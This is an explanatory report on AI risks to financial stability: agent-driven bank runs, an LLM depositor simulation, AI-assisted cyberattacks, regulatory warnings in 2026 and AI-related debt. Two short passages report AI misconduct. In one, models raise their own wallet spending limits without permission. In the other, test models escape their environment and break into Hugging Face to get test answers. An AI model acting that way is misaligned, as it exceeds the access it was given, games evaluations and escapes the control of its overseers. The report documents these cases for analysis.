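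They also tried three ways of helping depositors collectively keep their money in the bank. The bank could pay depositors to promise to stay, or ask them to promise without payment. In the third, depositors formed their own coalition. Members had their deposits locked in the bank, had to give several rounds' notice before leaving, and could vote to tell outsiders how much money the coalition had locked up. With coalitions, the bank failed in 9 of 35 episodes, or 26 percent.

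| Model playing every depositor | Baseline | Paid promises | Unpaid promises | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Banks that survived, out of 35 | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |

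*Each model's row gives the number of episodes, out of five, in which the bank survived.*

Coalitions beat unpaid promises by only one episode, so the experiment does not show which works better. Coalitions helped partly because once members have locked up 6.52 of the 15 units, the others cannot withdraw the 8.48 that would ruin the bank. On average, members locked up 6.35 in the first round alone. The probability that depositors outside the coalition would withdraw also stayed near 20 percent, while at baseline it climbed towards 53 percent.

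The 77 percent figure is weak evidence about real banks. The game had no deposit insurance or central bank, and the instructions to the models mentioned neither. In each episode, a single model played every depositor, and also the bank when the bank had decisions to make, whereas real depositors would use a mixture of agents or none.

The instructions may have encouraged withdrawals. Fu and colleagues told each language model that it was simulating a depositor, and reminded it that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk". The answers may therefore reflect what the models have learned about frightened people rather than how they would manage a client's savings.

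Drawing decisions at random from the stated probabilities also made runs more likely. A depositor who gives a 7 percent probability of withdrawing is almost certain to stay for that round, but one who leaves cannot come back. If all 15 depositors gave that probability in each of 12 rounds, they would withdraw about 58 percent of the money on average, just enough to ruin the bank. A model that had to choose between staying and withdrawing might have stayed every time. Fu and colleagues mention testing direct choices as a possible further check.

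The researchers deliberately set the bank's finances near the tipping point, where it survives if depositors cooperate but can easily fail if they do not. When they repeated the baseline with a stronger bank, using four of the models, it still failed in 17 of 20 episodes. Under their solvency rule, that bank could have lost about 77 percent of its deposits before failing, so the original bank's fragility cannot explain all the failures. However, the four models did not include DeepSeek's, and the original bank had already failed in 19 of 20 episodes with those four.

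Each model played only five episodes, so chance could also have affected the results. Fu and colleagues calculate that a model whose bank failed all five times could still have a true survival rate of up to 43 percent. They did not test people in the same game, so the experiment cannot show whether agents run more readily than humans. It does show that several capable models can cause a viable bank to fail without being told to.

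### Could agents keep a bank steady?

When DeepSeek's model controlled all 15 depositors, none of them withdrew and the bank stayed open in all five baseline episodes. Fu and colleagues ran the model at a lower reasoning setting than its default, because at the default it often failed to finish its answer in time, so the result may have come from the setting rather than the model. A monoculture strengthens whatever tendency the shared model has, so a popular assistant that tended to leave deposits alone would make banks safer.

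Agents also have some advantages over a nervous customer. An agent could check whether insurance covers the whole balance, and do nothing if it does. It could also notice that a report concerns a bank in Memphis, not the customer's bank in Minneapolis. For reasons like these, Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to absorb small shocks and reduce day-to-day volatility, but they also expect it to make rare, severe crises worse.

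An agent could do still more good before any rumour started. If a customer told it to keep every balance below the insurance limit, it could spread the money across several banks, and the customer would lose nothing if any one of them failed. If agents had moved much of Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured money this way, the bank would still have shrunk, but over months instead of two days.

This works less well for large uninsured deposits. A company with $10 million in its account cannot easily spread it across 40 banks. Withdrawing at the first sign of trouble would mean some inconvenience and a little lost interest, while staying could mean losing part of the deposit. An agent instructed to protect the money would probably withdraw even if it judged the bank to be sound, because other clients' agents face the same choice and might withdraw too. Diamond's depositor withdraws for the same reason,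 despite knowing the story is false.

Agents could also weaken banks without reacting to bad news. Banks earn part of their profit from customers who accept low interest because moving their savings is a nuisance. If agents kept shifting savings to whichever bank paid most, banks would have to pay more for deposits or find other funding. Over time they would be less able to absorb losses, so a smaller shock could start a run, even among people without agents.

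### What banks have seen so far

Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, warned about AI agents acting for depositors in a speech at a conference on AI in finance on 16 November 2026. The Federal Reserve published the speech as *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Barr told the conference that customers once had to make transfers themselves, whereas agents could instantly detect differences in interest rates or signs of instability and move the money on their own. This could speed up "runs that unfold in minutes", leaving banks too little time to raise cash and regulators too little time to step in (Charles, 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*). If a quarter of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits had left in ten minutes, the bank would have had to pay out $4.2 billion a minute, about 48 times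 the average rate of withdrawal requests on the day of its run.

Barr presented this as a possibility. The actual events he described were more limited. Major banks had found AI agents trying to take actions in retail customers' accounts, and the banks could not verify who the agents were, whether the customers had consented, or whether the actions matched the customers' instructions. He did not name the banks and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026), did not say how many accounts were affected. *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) had already reported the problem on 23 October.

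The headline on Charles's article goes further than Barr did, because a bank that cannot verify consent does not know whether the customer gave it. Some of these agents may belong to criminals, while others may belong to customers who shared their passwords to get help with their bills. The second group matters more for a bank run, because it would show that people are beginning to let software act in their accounts. Barr's remarks do not show how large either group is, or whether any of the agents tried to move a whole balance.

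Agents already make payments outside the banking system. Charles reports that they have carried out more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment system from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. That figure doesn't include the value of the payments, and an agent that pays a few cents for data is very different from one that controls a family's savings. Charles also reports that nine out of ten AI models raised their own spending limits on digital wallets from the company Circle without human permission, but gives no details of the test. If agents can generally do this, a spending limit slows them down only if the bank enforces it on its own computers.

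### What still slows withdrawals

Experts told *American Banker* in the autumn of 2026 that they doubted AI agents would drain the banks soon. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reported that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made it hard for Meta's Muse or any other agent to move all consumers' deposits out of banks. Inertia would protect banks less if agents had permission to move money by default, because customers would then have to act to stop them.

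An agent first has to get into the account and past the bank's fraud checks. Banks look for logins and payments that do not fit the customer's habits, and may send a code to the customer's phone before releasing a large sum, so the agent has to wait for a person. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two speakers at an industry conference in June said banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. These controls might block an agent that the customer had authorised, which would slow a run, or let in one that nobody had authorised.

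Banks also limit how much a customer can send in one payment or in one day. Under a limit of $5,000 a day, a saver with $50,000 would need ten days to empty the account, however quickly the agent reacted, though a saver with $5,000 or less could withdraw everything on the first day. Companies, which withdrew most of the money in the 2023 runs, are slowed least because they have much higher limits so that they can pay wages and suppliers. A customer without an account at another bank must also open one and pass that bank's identity checks before moving the money.

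A bank cannot pay out money faster than it can raise it. Silicon Valley Bank could not borrow enough to cover the withdrawals it expected on the second day of its run. AI agents might have submitted those withdrawal requests in seconds, but most of the customers would still have been waiting for their money when the regulator closed the bank. Faster requests would mainly have shown sooner that the bank could not pay, and given Federal Reserve staff less time that night to look for collateral.

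Payment systems also add pauses. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, runs most of the day and night on weekdays but closes from Friday evening to Sunday evening. The authorities used that pause in March 2023. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's newer system for instant payments, never closes. It caps the size of each payment, and banks can set lower caps, but an agent with access to it could keep moving a customer's money through the weekend.

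## Could an AI-assisted cyberattack turn into a bank run?

A cyberattack could shut down a bank's computers, leaving customers and their AI agents unable to withdraw savings, and customers who cannot reach their money may fear that they have lost it. AI could help attackers find weaknesses in banking software and exploit them before banks can repair them. No documented attack of this kind had caused a bank run by early December 2026, but finance ministries and central banks worried about one for much of the year.

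### From an outage to a run

Suppose attackers disable a large bank's systems. Customers cannot see their balances or withdraw money, so at first the outage prevents a run on that bank. But it also gives them a reason to leave once service returns, because a company that could not pay its staff on time will not want to risk that happening again. Customers of other banks can still withdraw money, and they may wonder whether their own bank is next, especially if it uses the same technology supplier.

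Meanwhile, other banks notice that payments due from the disabled bank have not arrived. Danielsson (2026) argues in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that participants in a stressed market interpret an operational failure as insolvency. On a quiet day, a bank's treasurer would call to ask about the missing payment and wait. If other banks have just failed, the treasurer may cut off the disabled bank before asking what happened.

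The trouble can spread because banks pay one another partly with money they expect to receive the same day. Say Bank B starts the day with $1 billion, expects $3 billion from the disabled Bank A, and owes $3.5 billion to Bank C. Without the money from A, B can pay C only $1 billion. C is then $2.5 billion short, although nobody has attacked B or C. If A can receive payments but cannot send them, every payment to A also takes cash out of circulation. Each bank has good reason to hold back payments until it knows what it will receive, and if they all do, very little money moves.

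A central bank would normally lend B the missing $2.5 billion. But the money moves through the payment system, and Danielsson points out that if attackers have disabled that system, emergency funds may not reach the banks that need them. In that case, B could not pay C even if the central bank had approved the loan.

In *Cyber Runs*, Duffie and Younger (2019) examined whether twelve large US financial institutions, whose failure could endanger the whole financial system, could survive withdrawals after a cyberattack. In a fairly extreme case, they had enough cash and easily sold assets to cover withdrawals by wholesale depositors, meaning companies, funds and other institutions that place large sums. They could also borrow from the Federal Reserve.

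Duffie and Younger were less confident that payments would keep moving fast enough to protect the wider economy, since firms outside the banking system might not want to send money through banks that could be compromised. They suggested an emergency payment bank that would only process payments and would open only in such a crisis. Their reassuring result applies to very large institutions as they were in 2019, not to a bank as weak as Silicon Valley Bank.

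### Theft, outages and corrupted records

A cyber run could begin with stolen money, blocked access or corrupted data, according to Duffie and Younger. The authorities would need to respond differently to each.

Theft reduces what the bank owns. A bank that has $100 billion of assets and owes $92 billion can absorb a theft of $2 billion and remain solvent. A theft of $10 billion would make it insolvent, so a central bank loan would not save it. It would need new capital, or the resolution authority would have to take it over. Investigators can reduce the loss if they trace and freeze the money quickly, especially in the first hours.

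In an outage, the bank still has its money but cannot send it, so lending it more does not help. Engineers have to restore the systems or find another route for urgent payments, and the prudential regulator has to persuade other banks that the missing payments have a technical cause. The deposit insurer can do little for a family that needs to pay rent that day, because insurance pays out only when a bank fails.

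Corrupted records are probably the hardest problem to deal with. In 2020 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, warned that a cyber incident could become a systemic crisis if destroyed, encrypted or altered data eroded trust, according to Finextra's *ESRB warns cyber threats pose systemic risk*. Suppose a customer who deposited $40,000 finds a balance of $4,000. If the bank cannot trust any of its records, it cannot tell whether she is right. The deposit insurer does not know whom to pay, the central bank cannot check the bank's collateral, and the regulator cannot tell whether the bank is solvent. Even fully insured savers, who normally have no reason to run, might worry about proving what they are owed.

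The bank can go back to an earlier copy of its records, but it must first find out when the tampering began, because later copies may contain the same errors. Then it has to re-enter every payment made since that copy. On the first morning, the bank may not know whether it has had an ordinary outage or its records are wrong. After an ordinary outage, it should resume payments as soon as it safely can. If its records are wrong, it should keep payments stopped until it has checked them, or it may send money to the wrong people.

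### When an attack meets a crisis

Banks and the companies that run financial infrastructure contain most cyberattacks themselves. Danielsson accepts this, and argues that whether an attack becomes one of the rare systemic ones depends less on its size than on the condition of the financial system at the time. He calls an attack that lands during existing stress a "double coincidence". An outage that would be an expensive nuisance in a calm week could have made matters much worse on 1 October 2008, soon after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, or on 16 March 2020, when investors rushed for cash at the start of the Covid pandemic. On days like these, officials are already in emergency meetings and the banks' crisis teams are busy trying to raise money.

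The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows how little room for disruption there can be during a bank run. If an attack had made the bank's collateral records unavailable on the night of 9 March 2023, Federal Reserve staff would have had to stop trying to arrange a loan for it. If another California bank's app had gone down the next morning for unrelated reasons, its customers might well have assumed that it was failing too.

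Danielsson's argument grew out of a more reassuring one in *Cyber risk as systemic risk*. In that paper, Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae (2016) disputed the common claim that cyberattacks threaten the whole financial system, arguing that almost all cyber risk concerns individual firms. They argued that an attack could cause a systemic crisis only if it coincided almost perfectly with other events that were undermining confidence, and that only large states had the resources to arrange this.

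In his 2026 slides, Danielsson stresses that attackers can choose when to strike. If attacks came at random, with one serious attack a year and severe market stress on 1 percent of days, the two would coincide about once a century. But market prices and banks' use of central bank loans show when the system is under stress, and a hostile state can wait for such a moment. It could also create the stress, for instance with a false report about a bank or an attack on a smaller institution, and launch the main attack once people are frightened. Danielsson concludes that authorities should plan for an attack at the worst possible time, and that handling many attacks in calm conditions can make them overconfident.

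This is good advice for planning, but Danielsson doesn't estimate how likely such an attack is or give an example of a cyberattack that set off a financial crisis. Waiting is also risky for the attacker, because somebody may discover the hidden access or a routine software update may close it. Criminals who want money have little to gain from a crash, and a state with large investments abroad would lose some of its own wealth.

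AI weakens the 2016 claim about resources more than the claim about timing. Danielsson now thinks that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, can do work that once required skilled human attackers. Smaller states and criminal groups might therefore gain the means to carry out a serious attack, though they would still have to get the timing right.

### The warnings of 2026

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave access to about 40 companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could start repairing their systems before others built similar models.

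On Tuesday 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they had called in the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, and that JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions. Bloomberg's sources on the private meeting mentioned no new rules or deadlines.

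The government also wanted Anthropic to hold the model back. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that the company had agreed to do so "until our officials have figured everything out". None of the weaknesses Anthropic had described were specific to financial institutions, but one, a flaw in a web browser, could have let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

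The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and other financial firms on 10 April to discuss the same risks. The Bank of England planned to ask senior bankers and insurers how they were preparing.

The following week, the model was the main topic of many conversations at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Washington. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, said regulators had to assess the threat quickly. Some European regulators and bank executives complained that they could not, because most of them had no access to the model, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said she knew of no governance framework for such models.

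It was also unclear which international body should build one. Finance chiefs from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, discussed the idea that week but didn't settle on a plan. The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* reported that the Financial Stability Board had mostly left cyber risk to smaller groups like the G7, because some members were reluctant to be open in a body that includes countries such as China.

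In June, Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that the danger to payment systems had helped draw Bessent into AI policy. Financial institutions had warned him that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 trillion each working day. Private alternatives could not handle all of that. Banks were worried about outages before Mythos, and had been working with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve for years on other ways to move money during one. Mueller's sources described a possible weakness and did not report an attack on Fedwire.

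By then, Bessent had helped shape an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced AI models and put the Treasury in charge of a new cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Commerce Department had also imposed export controls on Mythos and its consumer version, Fable, and Anthropic was negotiating to bring both back online.

In July, two AI models attacked a real company without a person directing them. According to Danielsson, OpenAI was testing the models' ability to find and exploit security flaws, with the filters that normally block dangerous activity switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Danielsson calls it the first known case of its kind. The incident showed that current models could complete an attack on an outside company, although the target was not a bank and the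 aim was not to cause harm.

In the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Financial Stability Board, 2026), sent to the group of major economies on 28 August, Bailey warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and undermine confidence across the financial system. Vasques (2026), in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, reported that he was especially concerned about the small number of technology suppliers on which many financial firms depend. An attack on one of these suppliers could disable many banks at once, including banks in countries with strong defences.

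He asked governments to make the safe release and use of AI models a priority. Many countries had no effective procedures for this, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. He asked financial firms to repair weaknesses faster, prepare for several firms or suppliers failing together, and be able to rebuild important systems and data from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) lists this ability to rebuild among the letter's priorities for financial institutions. It would matter most after an attack on a bank's records, when nobody could trust what was still on the old machines.

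The Financial Stability Board cannot itself order an AI company to delay a model or a bank to rebuild its systems. It said in a press release that it was considering what it could do within its mandate (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The ECB went further, telling euro area banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with the threats from new AI models.

### What happened after the Binance theft

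On 29 October, two days before the ECB's deadline, thieves stole about $6.3 billion of cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance stopped withdrawals for more than two days and began allowing them again on the morning of Sunday 1 November. Its customers, who had an obvious reason to leave, could then do so.

Most Binance customers stayed. They withdrew just over $4.6 billion after the reopening and deposited about $1 billion, according to CBS News' *Binance customers withdraw more than $4.6 billion after crypto heist* (2026). The net outflow of $3.64 billion was 2.1 percent of the $171 billion on the platform. It had reached $4.72 billion, or around 3 percent, by the time AsiaOne published *Binance clients pull $6b after hack as crypto world studies fallout* (2026), and Binance said withdrawals were stabilising. By comparison, Silicon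 Valley Bank's customers asked for 25 percent of its deposits in one working day. Binance had larger outflows in late 2022, about $6 billion in 72 hours, after the rival exchange FTX collapsed.

Binance told customers that it would cover the whole loss. By the time it reported the first withdrawals, it had replaced about 95 percent of the stolen assets from corporate, emergency and insurance funds, according to The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026). Issuers of stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value, froze about half of the stolen assets. The pause in withdrawals gave Binance time to arrange and announce all this before customers could take their money out. No one can say how many customers would have left if withdrawals had stayed open on 29 October, or if Binance had been slower to promise repayment.

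AI played some part in this large theft, which did not lead to a run. Binance said the thieves had used fake job interviews and one of its internal AI tools (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

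Binance survived without a lender of last resort because it had enough money of its own. The thieves took the equivalent of about 3.7 percent of the assets on the platform. If they had taken $20 billion, Binance's $6 billion would have covered less than a third of it. The company would have had to find new investors or pass losses on to its customers, who had no public deposit insurance. Fischer (2026) notes in *Learning the Hard Way* that a proposed US law on crypto markets would not have required insurance protection like that of US securities brokers. Fischer works for Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Popowicz (2026) reports in *UAE regulator working with Binance after crypto heist* that a regulator in the United Arab Emirates was working with the company after the theft, but supervision does not cover losses.

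A bank would have more help available than a crypto exchange, but it would also be more fragile. An exchange that keeps its customers' assets in custody can return them, whereas a bank has lent out most of its deposits. Traders can manage without their crypto for a weekend, but if a bank stopped withdrawals for two working days, employers could not pay wages and the bank's regulator might close it. But thieves would find it harder to get away with $6 billion from a bank because, as Fischer points out, stolen crypto is much easier to launder than ordinary money.

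### Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

Danielsson thinks AI gives attackers the advantage, because a defender has to protect every part of a system while an attacker needs only one weak point. One weak point is enough to get in, but to cause a run, an attacker must also reach the payment systems or customer records, avoid detection, and do damage that the bank cannot quickly undo. The bank has a chance to stop the attack at each stage, and AI can help it search far more activity than its staff could check.

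Defenders can also use the same models to find their own weaknesses first. Dimon said in April that Mythos "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". Those vulnerabilities already existed, and JPMorgan was better off knowing about them. But this head start may be short, because Danielsson puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, only months behind the frontier. A few months may be enough for JPMorgan, but a small bank that rents its software has to wait for its supplier to fix it, and many banks outside the United States did not have early access at all.

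Bailey told firms and authorities to expect "a higher volume of vulnerabilities and a faster pace of patching". AI can speed up the discovery of flaws more easily than a bank can speed up repairs, because the bank must test each change to the systems that hold its accounts, and a faulty repair could itself cause an outage.

Some repairs also take years. Banks use encryption to protect customers' logins and confirm that payment instructions are genuine. *The Record* reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that US officials urged a faster move away from current encryption methods in early December 2026, after unpublished discoveries about them. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". If attackers could forge a bank's digital signature, they could make false payment instructions look real. A bank cannot replace such methods on its own, because both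 ends of a payment have to use the same one.

Banks may also spend too little on cyber defence. In the model presented in *Cybersecurity and financial stability* (Anand, Duley and Gai, 2022), banks share digital infrastructure, so each benefits from the others' security spending and is tempted to spend less itself. The threat of a run pushes banks to spend more, but the system as a whole still has too little protection. Anand and colleagues found that rules on negligence, requirements to hold more liquid assets and official notices about basic security could all help. The model is theoretical and does not measure how much banks underspend, but it suggests that regulators cannot leave security spending to each bank, particularly if AI makes it cheaper for attackers to find the weakest one.

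## How could AI cause a wider economic crash, and who would respond?

False reports, AI agents and cyberattacks could all leave a bank short of cash. AI could also reduce the value of the loans and investments that a bank relies on for income. The prices of AI companies could collapse, AI trading programs could all sell at once, or AI could replace workers and firms so quickly that many could not repay their debts. A trading crash could happen in minutes. A collapse in AI company prices or widespread defaults would probably take months, and a central bank loan would not make up for the losses.

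### A fall in AI company values

Investors pay high prices for AI companies because they expect very large profits. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament, Lagarde (2026) noted that analysts expected earnings per share at technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to grow about 45 percent a year for three to five years. At that rate, earnings would triple in three years and rise more than sixfold in five. She thought that price competition from a cheaper open-source model or shortages of energy, chips or grid connections could disappoint investors.

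The damage would depend on who had paid for the investment. Danielsson, drawing on a column he wrote with Robert Macrae in 2025, argues that shareholders' losses are not in themselves a loss to society. Yahoo lost out to Google, for example, but the internet remained. A bust endangers the financial system through debt, especially debt that banks hold.

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and turns out to be worth $6 billion. If shareholders paid for all of it, they bear the whole $4 billion loss. If they put in $2 billion and a bank lent the other $8 billion, they lose their $2 billion and the bank loses $2 billion. If the bank started with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, it now has $98 billion of assets and $6 billion of capital. To get its capital back to 8 percent of assets, it must either raise $2 billion from investors or shrink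 its assets by $23 billion. If it shrinks, businesses that have nothing to do with AI may lose their loans.

Danielsson thinks that if bondholders, insurers, hedge funds or pension funds hold the debt, the losses stay with them. A pension fund that loses money may have to pay smaller pensions, but its members cannot all demand their savings at once, as a bank's depositors can.

The last two big crashes in the United States broadly fit this argument. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, the Nasdaq share index lost 80 percent of its value and the country went into recession. The banking system held up, though. The housing bust a few years later hit banks and other lenders directly. Nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs, and household wealth fell by 26 percent.

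Losses that fall only on shareholders can still hurt banks indirectly. Ramzanali cites an estimate that an AI bust on the scale of the dot-com crash could destroy over $20 trillion of American household wealth. If households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar they lost, a figure chosen here for illustration, they would spend $600 billion less a year. Some of the shops, builders and restaurants that lost business would then default on their loans.

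### Who has lent to the AI companies?

Big technology companies could fund much of their AI buildout from the cash they were bringing in, but in 2026 they borrowed heavily. The Federal Reserve first examined this borrowing closely in its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November, and the ECB published its own analysis five days later. The Federal Reserve's figures below come from Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, and the ECB's from Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*.

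| What the central banks counted | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October (Federal Reserve) | over $680 billion |
| Publicly traded debt for advanced computing still outstanding (Federal Reserve) | over $1.1 trillion |
| Leases that seven technology companies have signed but not yet started (Federal Reserve) | over $1 trillion |
| The same companies' guarantees and purchase commitments (Federal Reserve) | over $2 trillion |
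| Off-balance-sheet commitments of eight companies (ECB) | over $4 trillion |
| Exposure of the largest US banks to technology firms and related borrowers (Federal Reserve) | close to $1 trillion |

These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some obligations more than once. The commitments also run over many years, and the Federal Reserve cautions that they are not directly comparable with debt. Still, borrowing is growing very fast. Companies issued $130 billion of debt for advanced computing in all of 2023, about a fifth of the 2026 figure.

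Meta made such a commitment for its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. A joint venture built the data centre, and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80 percent of the venture, so the full debt stayed off Meta's balance sheet. In deals like this, the owner of a data centre borrows from banks, bond investors or private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system. The lenders rely on the technology company's promise to pay for using the building. Under US accounting rules, the technology company does not record the lease until the building is in use.

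The ECB expects that if profits disappointed, these debts would gradually appear on the technology companies' balance sheets and worsen their credit ratings. Borrowing could then cost a company more when it most needed money.

Some of the companies also finance their own customers. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales rise, but it is hard to tell how much the AI company would have bought if the money had come from someone else. Chipmakers also guarantee the future value of some chips so that buyers can borrow against them. If the AI company failed, the chipmaker could lose its investment and a customer, and also have to pay out on the guarantee.

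### Would an AI bust be painful or systemic?

In Europe, there is fairly strong evidence that a bust would be painful but manageable. Lagarde told the parliamentarians that euro area investors and companies had little exposure to AI-related debt "for now", and that a shock would reach them mainly through falling share prices and contagion between markets. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets and had plenty of capital and cash.

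US banks have lent more, but the Federal Reserve described the banking system as sound and resilient. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the Fed's annual stress test, which estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession, covers these exposures. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the same Federal Reserve report for the Chinese news service Yicai, adds that banks' capital was near record highs and that the funding risk from their deposits was well below its 2022 peak.

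The $1 trillion of exposure is also much larger than any likely loss, since it includes lending to electricity suppliers and some of the world's most profitable companies. If the banks lost 2 percent of it, the loss would be $20 billion, about what the FDIC first expected to lose on Silicon Valley Bank alone. A 20 percent loss would be $200 billion, which would be far more serious, though the country's largest banks would share it.

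Bank share prices also offered some reassurance, at least until mid-2025. In *Good AI, bad for banks?* (June 2025), Kerbl, an economist at Austria's central bank, tested whether bank shares moved with those of the chipmaker Nvidia, his measure of progress in AI. He found no statistically significant effect for US banks. European banks' shares rose slightly with Nvidia's, though the smallest banks' shares fell. But he measured how bank shares responded to news about AI before most of the recent borrowing, so his results are weak evidence of how banks would cope with a collapse in AI companies' value.

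The argument for a systemic crash depends mostly on lenders outside the banking system. According to the Federal Reserve, high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (investment companies that lend to smaller firms) and other private lenders hold the riskier AI debt. By Danielsson's reasoning, any losses should fall only on these lenders' investors. But banks lend to some of these firms, and Vujčić warned that this could expose even banks with little AI debt of their own to losses. According to Ara (2026), the ECB had already warned in May 2026 that greater exposure to US private credit could put European finance at risk.

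It is also hard to find out who would bear the losses. Barr said in his November speech that this could make a sell-off worse, because investors would not know where the risk was. Investors who can't tell which banks have lent to a failing fund may sell all their bank shares.

Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre, thinks this combination of size and obscure financing could cause a crash like the one in 2008. He describes two possible outcomes. In a sectoral bust, technology companies stop construction and lay off staff, and some of their suppliers fail. In an economy-wide crash, creditors' losses also make banks lend less to other industries. Those industries then lay off workers, who spend less.

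Which outcome is more likely depends on how much the banks have lent to the private lenders and what collateral they hold against those loans. The published totals are not enough to determine this. For the euro area at the end of 2026, the evidence suggests a painful bust that banks could survive. The evidence for the United States is less reassuring, and the rapid growth in borrowing could change both assessments within a year or two.

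A bust could reach depositors in several steps. For example, a technology company might cancel its plans for new data centres, and a developer that counted on its rent might then default. The private credit fund that lent to the developer would lose money, and its investors might try to withdraw. The fund can limit withdrawals, as private credit funds were already doing in 2026, according to 樊's summary. It may also draw on a credit line from its bank. If investors suspect that the bank has lent too much to such funds, they may sell its shares, and uninsured depositors may take the falling price as a warning.

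A halt in funding for AI start-ups could also hurt banks more directly, because the start-ups would have to live off their deposits. A bank that served many of them could lose much of its funding even if it had made no bad loans. Silicon Valley Bank had begun to lose deposits this way before its run.

The prudential regulator is best placed to act before a bust, because it can make banks report their loans to private credit funds and hold more capital against those loans. Once the bust begins, the regulator and the central bank have to work out which banks have suffered real losses and which have only lost investors' confidence.

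### Could AI trading programs all sell at once?

Share prices could fall much faster if many investors let the same AI models make their decisions, as with the model monoculture among depositors described earlier. Barr warned in the same speech that greater reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).

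Suppose ten funds will each sell $1 billion of shares if prices fall by a set amount, and every $1 billion sold pushes prices down by another half a percentage point. If the funds use different models, one might sell after a fall of 3 percent, the next after 4 percent, and so on. When prices fall by 3 percent, only the first fund sells, and the fall stops at 3.5 percent. If all ten funds use the same model and sell after a fall of 3 percent, the same news leads them to sell $10 billion together, and the fall reaches 8 percent.

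The programs can act together without communicating. Danielsson points out that one program's sales move the price, and other programs may treat that movement as new information and sell too. Selling early can also reduce losses. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion because they were the slowest to react. Programs that have learned from such cases may therefore sell early.

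Kerbl doubts that AI will make herding much worse. Investors have used algorithms and shared data for decades, and they hold different portfolios and accept different amounts of risk, so the same model may give them different advice. Each sale also lowers the price, which makes the next sale less attractive. This last point is persuasive on an ordinary day but weaker in a crisis, when an investor who has borrowed to buy shares may have to sell because the price has fallen. The Federal Reserve reported in November that hedge funds' borrowing was at its highest since the data began in 2013, though a small number of funds accounted for most of it.

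Automated selling has contributed to market losses before. On 19 October 1987, US share prices had their largest one-day fall, partly because many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices dropped. In August 2007, several funds with similar computer-driven strategies lost heavily when they tried to exit the same positions at the same time. Neither case involved generative AI.

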